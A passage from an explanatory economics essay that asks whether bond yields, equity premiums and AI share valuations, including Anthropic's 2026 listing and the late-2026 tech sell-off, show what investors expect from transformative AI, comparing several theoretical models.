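If AI becomes the whole economy, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about 3 points. Investors cannot count on a jump, so they still value safe bonds in case none comes. Shares pay best after a jump, when people are already rich and an extra dollar matters less to them, so investors want a higher average return for holding shares. In the three scenarios, where the AI sector is smaller, the equity premium rises by between 0.03 and 0.6 points.

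### Whether the companies are investing correctly

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that spending reflects managers' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than later demand justified. A similar calculation based on their spending would have implied a large rise in productivity, but their profits never reflected one.

Companies can build too much even if they are right about the technology. If each expects to win most of the market, together they build for several times the customers that exist. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming that each company in turn is the only survivor and needs all its own equipment. The productivity jump that would justify its spending is then 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. These jumps are still large,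 and the companies cannot all be the only survivor. If some fail, part of the investment is wasted and GDP rises less.

Wachter and Wachter consider the American railways the closest precedent. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies later abandoned 63 percent of it, mostly decades afterwards, when cars and motorways took over. But output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. They conclude that a boom can overshoot and still reflect a real gain in productivity.

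The comparison with railways gives less support to predictions of explosive growth. Nearly tripling in 60 years is growth of only 1.7 percent a year, even if railways caused all of it. Railway track also lasts for decades, so companies that built too early could wait for traffic to grow. AI chips last about four years, so a company that buys too many will have to replace them before demand catches up.

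Managers can also invest too little, for example because they fear risk or want to keep prices high. In that case, 2.7 would be an underestimate. But overbuilding looks more likely while the companies are racing for the same customers.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

High prices for AI shares could also reflect people's fear that they could lose much of their wages if AI takes over their work. AI companies could prosper in that case, so buying their shares is a way to insure against the loss. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this idea. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, wrote a specification, and AI agents produced nearly all of the paper from it. The preface discloses some errors, including a flawed proposition about whether households would block AI development, but that proposition does not affect the results on share prices.

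In Chen's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level. If the household's risk aversion is 4, an extra dollar becomes worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before, which makes the dividends about ten times as valuable to it.

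| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

(The first row follows from Chen's formula.) A 1 percent yearly chance of the leap raises the economy's expected growth by only half a percentage point but makes AI shares almost three times as expensive. If the household received its full share of the gains, the same chance would slightly lower the price of AI shares, because they would pay most when the household needed money least. A risk of extinction would also lower the price. If one leap in five killed everyone, AI shares would cost $20.50 instead of $26.50.

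Wachter and Wachter therefore disagree with Chen about whether AI shares are risky or a form of insurance. If an AI boom makes investors richer, AI shares are risky and should earn a high average return. If it makes investors poorer, the shares are insurance, and investors will accept a low return. Which model fits better depends on how AI divides income between wages and capital.

The insurance argument is weaker because wealthy people own most shares, and many of them depend little on wages. Chen's evidence is also imprecise. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but some of the additional rise reflects higher profits, not a higher price for each dollar of profit.

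The argument also requires that investors cannot buy shares in the private companies that would gain most. If they could, they would insure themselves fully and most of the insurance premium in share prices would disappear. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, both listed in 2026, so some of the premium should already have gone. But Anthropic offered only about 5 percent of the company, and investors cannot buy into AI companies that do not exist yet.

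### Valuations and the sell-off of late 2026

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing in history, selling shares at $83 each (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34 percent above that price on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), implying a value of about $2 trillion. Yet the company was still making a loss by standard accounting rules and had committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

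The share-price formula gives a rough estimate of the payments to shareholders needed to justify a $1.5 trillion value for Anthropic. Suppose the company pays nothing for five years, its payments then grow by 5 percent a year, and investors demand the 15 percent return that Wachter and Wachter assume for the AI sector. The payments would have to start at about $300 billion a year, which is enormous for one company but only about 1 percent of current US GDP. Investors could pay this price without expecting explosive growth, as long as they expected Anthropic to keep a large share of the profits from AI.

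Technology shares sold off after the midterm elections, two weeks before the listing. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, Nvidia 9 percent and an index of chip companies 12 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028.

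A delay in profits could alone explain a fall of this size. If all of a company's future profits arrive a year late and investors demand a return of 15 percent, its shares lose 13 percent of their value. Investors may therefore have sold because they expected AI profits to come later, while still expecting them to be just as large. Brooks found that long-term bond yields barely moved that week.

Lenders were worried about companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose to a record of nearly $1.3 million. The lenders' worry is a reason to doubt that all the spending on AI will pay off.

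Share prices also responded to news that had little to do with AI's effect on the economy. Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in market value in one day when it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026).

A recovery in late November did not last. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent to 7,297 and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). Oracle, which needs the largest productivity jump in Wachter and Wachter's calculation, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its target for the quarter.

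Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). If investors had suddenly expected much slower growth across the economy, other companies' shares would probably have fallen too. But a weak jobs report had also lowered bond yields, which helps homebuilders and retailers, so we can't tell from the day's prices whether investors doubted AI companies' profits or economic growth.

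## Reasons interest rates might not reveal expected growth

In December 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about a tenth of what it would be if investors were certain of 30 percent growth. Investors may correctly think such growth is unlikely or far off, or they may be failing to see it coming. Alternatively, the formula that links growth to interest rates may leave out something important.

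Bond yields alone cannot show which explanation is right. Chow and colleagues repeat the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 warning that comparing a market price with the "correct" price tests both the investors and the theory of the correct price. If yields look too low, either the investors or the theory could be wrong. But the explanations have different implications for share prices and borrowing, which can help to tell them apart.

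### If investors are right

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave very rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance and expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. If bond investors agree, that prospect would add just 0.1 or 0.2 points to real yields.

The main reason to trust investors is that anyone who spots a mispriced asset can profit by trading it, which helps to correct the price. Chow and colleagues give an example from 1954. After the US announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent, while those of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat. The bombs did contain lithium, although this was still secret. As in the Challenger case, though, investors could expect to learn fairly soon whether they were right.

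Readers of Chow and colleagues' essay argued on an online forum about how quickly markets had reacted to Covid-19. The Dow Jones index levelled off in January 2020 and began to crash on 20 February. Some thought this was slow, because forum members had been warning about the virus since late January. Others replied that investors sold as soon as the virus was clearly spreading in several countries outside China, about three weeks before most people became alarmed. Either way, the delay lasted weeks, while investors have had years to think about AI.

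Another reader objected that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and doubted that trading firms had any estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. This objection was more plausible in January 2023 than it is now, when the chair of the Federal Reserve gives speeches about AI and growth. A narrower version is still plausible. Many investors may have a view on AI over the next five years, but very few try to forecast the economy 30 years ahead.

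### How to bet that investors are wrong

Someone convinced that investors underestimate AI can short-sell long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. The gain depends on the bonds' duration, a measure of how strongly their price responds to yields. If the duration is 20 years, a rise of one percentage point in yields lowers the price by roughly 20 percent. Chow and colleagues name a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds with about that duration.

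She sells $100,000 of the fund, and real yields then rise by two points. The rule of thumb implies a fall of 40 percent, but the actual fall is about 33 percent, because each further rise in yields acts on a price that is already lower. She buys the fund back for $67,000 and keeps $33,000. (For the same reason, the three-point rise in Chow and colleagues' own example would lower the price by about 45 percent, less than the 60 percent they give.)

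While she waits, she has to pay the bonds' owner whatever the bonds earn, about 5.4 percent a year including inflation, and she earns about 3.9 percent on the cash from the sale. If those rates last, the bet costs her about 1.5 percent a year before fees. The table shows her gain or loss, with later amounts converted to their value today.

| What happens to real yields | Gain or loss on $100,000 |
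|---|---|
| Rise 2 points at once | +$33,000 |
| Rise 2 points after ten years | +$22,000 |
| Stay the same for ten years | −$16,000 |
| Fall 1 point at once | −$22,000 |
| Fall 2 points at once | −$49,000 |

Even if she is right in the end, yields may fall first. Her broker will want collateral against her losses, and if she has only $20,000 to put up, a fall of one percentage point forces her to close the bet before it can pay off.

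The bet would have made money since May 2023, because the 30-year real yield has risen enough to lower the price of such bonds by about 29 percent. But the bet makes money if yields rise for any reason, so a profit would not show that AI was the cause.

She could also take out a long-term loan at a fixed rate and spend the money now. If she borrows $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 3.3 percent and repays it all at the end, she owes about $265,000 in today's prices. If explosive growth has made her 50 times as rich by then, paying that is no harder than paying $5,300 today. Unlike short selling, this works even if bond investors never change their minds. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow this way to pay for AI safety research.

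Someone who expects explosive growth might still not borrow against her future income. Few households can borrow for 30 years at the government's interest rate, and if growth stays ordinary, she has to repay the loan out of an ordinary income. Borrowing would be especially reckless if she expects AI to take over her job.

### Why few people may try

Professional traders rarely wait that long. One reader of the 2023 essay said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, would use the firm's money for a multi-year bet on interest rates. A trader who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

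Short sellers also need other investors to adopt their view before the growth arrives. Another reader pointed out that the view might stop spreading once everyone open to it had already bet. Investors who expect this have less reason to bet, which makes the view more likely to stop spreading.

The bet may also pay off only when the woman is already richer and values extra money less. Suppose she sees an even chance of gaining $33,000, and otherwise expects to give up after ten years with a loss of $16,000. On average she gains $8,500. But if she is already five times as rich when she wins, and γ is 1, the $33,000 is worth only as much to her as $6,600 is today. The bet then costs her the equivalent of $4,700 on average. If AI kills everyone, she gains nothing. Chow and colleagues accept that investors would have no chance to correct their mistake if a catastrophe came overnight, though they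 think this requires very specific beliefs about how AI will develop.

These obstacles could stop a small group of believers from moving a market worth many trillions of dollars. They explain less well why rich believers would not bet on higher interest rates. The people most confident in AI include founders and employees of AI companies, and some of them have enormous fortunes. But most of that wealth is already in AI shares, so a bet on higher rates would pay off mainly in a future where they are rich anyway.

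### If the gains go to owners of risky assets

The standard formula treats a country as one person whose spending grows with GDP. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, dropped this assumption in a 2026 paper. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, transformative AI in his model raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium widens from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

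According to Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their extra demand for safe assets pushes the safe rate down.

Applying the interest-rate formula to different people separately shows why this could happen. With impatience of 1 percent and γ at 1, an owner of AI companies who expects her spending to grow by 15 percent a year will lend only at 16 percent or more. A worker who expects his spending to shrink by 1 percent a year will lend at zero. If workers do most of the lending, the safe rate can stay low during a boom. Owners would want to borrow from them to buy more shares, but only up to a point, because of the risk of ruinous losses.

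Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2023. They replied that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save should be the main influence on interest rates. This is a strong objection in the United States, where people without shares own little else. Chow and colleagues also argued that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit nearly everyone, but this is less convincing because workers as a group gain almost nothing in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030.

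Wachter and Wachter also find that risk keeps the safe rate low. Maresca's model differs in the size of the equity premium. If the safe rate is 3 percent before AI and profits grow as fast as the economy, then by the share-price formula a share costs 14 times next year's profit before AI and 11 times afterwards, despite the faster growth. Chen instead predicts that AI shares will be expensive, because workers in that model can buy them as insurance.

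### A race for wealth before AI arrives

An earlier paper by the same economist, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about interest rates. It assumes that AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and that productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. Households then divide the income of the AI workers according to how much capital each one owns when AI arrives.

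People have a second reason to own capital if it could bring them a claim on future AI labour. Suppose a machine earns 2 percent a year, and there is a 5 percent chance that AI arrives next year. If each dollar of capital would then bring a claim on AI labour worth another $2, the claim adds about 10 percentage points to the expected return on capital. Anyone who lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, so lenders ask for about 12 percent interest instead of 2.

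The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more, and higher values favour the rich more strongly. The table shows first-year real interest rates under two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

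| | One year, Cotra | 30 years, Cotra | One year, Metaculus | 30 years, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Strongly favouring the rich (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Because all the households in the race save more, none gets ahead, and they consume less in the meantime. At the start they save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca calls extreme. For comparison, US private investment in 2026 was less than a fifth of GDP, by Furman's figures. Without the race, households would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years.

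The supply of AI labour is also fixed in this model, so one household can get more only if another gets less. In reality firms can build more AI workers, which would probably weaken the race. Maresca leaves that case to later research.

If the model is even roughly right, it widens the gap between theory and markets. The actual 30-year real yield is well below every 30-year rate in the table, including those without a race. Low yields would then be stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

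According to Blockworks, Maresca sees the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. Their models differ mainly in which assets people can buy. Lenders demand a high interest rate in the 2025 model because everyone can instead buy capital that brings a share of AI's income, while many workers in the 2026 model accept a low rate because they can buy only safe assets.

### A boom that ends in cheap money

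The distribution of income matters in another way if rich people save a larger share of what they earn. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that workers spend all their wages, while owners of capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. In the long run, the interest rate is then

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to be wealthy. Suppose ρ is 4 percent and θW is 1, so the rate is 2 percent. If AI makes the owners four times as wealthy, θW rises to 4 and the rate falls to 0.8 percent.

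Cheap money in turn makes a larger stock of AI capital affordable. The economy can therefore settle either at a low level of capital, with little AI, or at a high one. But sensible investors who start at the low level will never pay enough for AI capital to move the economy to the high one. Getting there takes a period of mistaken optimism:

1. Investors overestimate the return on AI capital and bid up its price.
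2. High prices encourage firms to build more of it, and their demand for funds raises the interest rate.
3. Returns disappoint, and the optimism fades. If investors first expected 4 points of extra return and learn at a rate of 0.2 a year, they still expect 2 points after five years and 1 point after 15.
4. If firms have built enough by then, prices fall but the capital remains, and the interest rate settles below where it began. If the optimism fades too soon, the boom collapses and the economy returns to its starting point.

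In the successful case, wages rise because firms add ordinary equipment along with AI, but labour's share of income falls. Investors who bought at the peak bear the losses.

A 30-year bond covers both a boom and the years after it, so its yield can be modest even in the middle of the boom. Five years at 5 percent followed by 25 years at 1.5 percent average about 2.1 percent. This might help explain why ten-year real yields rose more than 30-year ones in 2026.

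Caballero's numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The economy in the model also stops growing once it reaches a higher level of output. The model therefore shows how AI could make a country permanently richer without high interest rates, but it has little bearing on sustained growth of 30 percent. While the owners' consumption is still growing, each percentage point of that growth adds a percentage point to the interest rate, as in the standard formula.

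### Faster growth makes government debt safer

US government bonds are less safe than the standard formula assumes. For example, the government might let inflation reduce the real value of its debt, and investors want compensation for such risks. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (The Two Cents) that faster growth would reduce these risks, because tax revenue rises with incomes while much government spending does not. By official rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care.

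They calculate what faster growth would do to the value of the debt, which is now about $32 trillion:

| | 0.1 points more growth | 0.5 points more growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the value of the debt | $1.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| The same, if interest rates did not rise with growth | $2.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

With an extra half a percentage point of growth, government debt would reach 124 percent of GDP by 2055 instead of 172 percent. The $1.3 trillion gain is about 4 percent of the debt's value. The essay equates this gain with a fall in yields of 0.7 percentage points in one place and about 1 point in another. The first figure is consistent with an average debt duration of nearly six years, and the second with the four years that Chow and colleagues estimate.

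If investors expect AI to raise growth only slightly, this fiscal effect could easily outweigh the usual upward effect of growth on real rates, so yields might fall. By Chow and colleagues' estimates, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise real rates by only 0.05 to 0.14 points. But the fiscal effect is limited, because bonds cannot become any safer once investors are certain of being repaid. Removing the whole ten-year term premium, which the San Francisco Fed put at 1.31 points, would offset little of the 15 to 40 points that explosive growth would add to real rates. Yields would therefore still rise if investors confidently expected explosive growth.

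It also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. On current plans the government will run deficits for the next 30 years, so in their calculation the whole value of the debt comes from surpluses after 2055. They set the size of those surpluses to match today's bond prices.

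The bond manager PIMCO found some support for the fiscal argument. It studied the real interest rate investors could lock in for a five-year period starting five years later. That rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since January 2023, but it fell by a total of about 1 point on the 43 days when developers released important AI models. PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premiums, as the fiscal argument predicts. It suggests that workers who fear for their jobs may also be saving more, as in Maresca's 2026 model. The fall on the 43 days is large, but it could partly be luck. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, its moves on 43 random days would often add up to a change of 0.4 points in either direction.

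### New goods and the value of future money

Growth raises interest rates only if an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich. Nicholas Decker disputes that assumption in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* He argues that growth brings better goods as well as more of the existing ones. If future televisions cost the same but are far better, a dollar will buy more pleasure later than it does now. People would then save more, and AI could lower interest rates.

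Medicine is a stronger example than television. Someone who already owns everything she wants might still pay a great deal for a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to her life, and she cannot buy one today at any price.

In the comments on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one economist replied that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar without reversing it. The economist agreed that much longer lives could be an exception, depending on their cost. The size of the required effect also counts against Decker's argument. With growth of 30 percent, impatience of 1 percent and γ at 1, new goods would have to raise the value of an extra dollar by 28 percent a year to keep the real rate at 3 percent.

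Errors in official statistics may matter more. When statisticians miss improvements in products, they overstate inflation, so inflation-protected bonds pay out too much and investors accept a lower official yield. With γ at 1, if growth of 30 percent showed up in the statistics as only 5 percent, these bonds would yield 6 percent instead of 31.

Chow and colleagues mention a related exception in their 2023 draft. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, they have no reason to save less when growth enriches everyone equally. Chow and colleagues expect this to weaken the link between growth and interest rates but not eliminate it, since most people also care about what they can buy. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

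### Whether people facing extinction save less

Suppose a man has $5 million to last him 50 years, earns no interest, and learns that there is a 50 percent chance the world will end in five years. If γ is 1, his best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and then, if he is still alive, $91,000 a year. Without the threat, he would spend $100,000 a year for all 50 years. A threat this large would raise the five-year interest rate by about 14 percentage points under the standard formula.

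But the better plan is worth no more to him than having 3 percent more to spend each year under the old one. That is a small reward for changing his habits, and the change would leave him poorer for the rest of his life if the world survives. So he might reasonably plan as if it will, since his savings matter only in that case. If most people did so, interest rates would stay low even if fear of extinction were widespread.

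There is only limited evidence that people save less if they expect human extinction. In American survey data, people who are pessimistic about how long they will live tend to save less, even after researchers allow for differences in income and attitudes to risk. But a person who expects to die early may still want to leave money to her children, a reason to save that would not apply if she expected everyone to die.

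Studies of the Cold War come closer to the question, but Chow and colleagues describe them inconsistently. In their January 2023 essay, they say that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In their November draft, they say that such people saved more in American data, but that a comparison of 19 rich countries suggested the opposite. Many people also expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, who would have needed their savings.

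### How to tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Long-term real yields | Share prices | Saving and borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors rightly doubt explosive growth | Close to what ordinary causes explain | AI shares can be high if investors expect large profits | Little change beyond AI companies' own projects |
| Investors are wrong | Low, then a sudden rise | Could move either way when opinion changes | A few believers borrow heavily, most people do not |
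| Gains go to owners of risky assets | Slightly lower | Low for each dollar of profit | Wage earners save more in safe assets |
| Race for wealth | Far higher before AI arrives | High, because ownership brings a claim on AI's income | Very high saving, and strong demand for loans to buy capital |
| Rich owners save more | Higher in the boom, lower afterwards | Rise too far, then fall | Heavy investment first, plentiful savings later |
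| Government debt becomes safer | Government yields fall compared with those of companies | No clear effect | The government borrows less relative to GDP |
| New goods keep money valuable | Little change, unless people fear extinction | High across the whole market | People save for what they will be able to buy |
| People ignore extinction risk | Rise only with expected growth | Lower if investors fear extinction | No rush to borrow and spend |

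Evidence from 2026 fits some of these explanations better than others. Real yields rose while AI companies invested heavily, as Caballero expects during a boom, although deficits and central bank policy also pushed yields up. American shares were expensive compared with their dividends, which is hard to reconcile with an equity premium of more than 20 percent.

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell rather than rising around the release of new AI models. Workers' anxiety, safer government debt and lower expectations for growth could each explain this. But yields on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell, so safer government debt cannot be the only reason.

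Household finances could show what people expect from AI more clearly than bond yields do. If people fear that AI will take their wages, those in the most exposed jobs should save more than others with the same income and put the money in safe assets. If people expect AI to make them rich, they should save less and borrow more.
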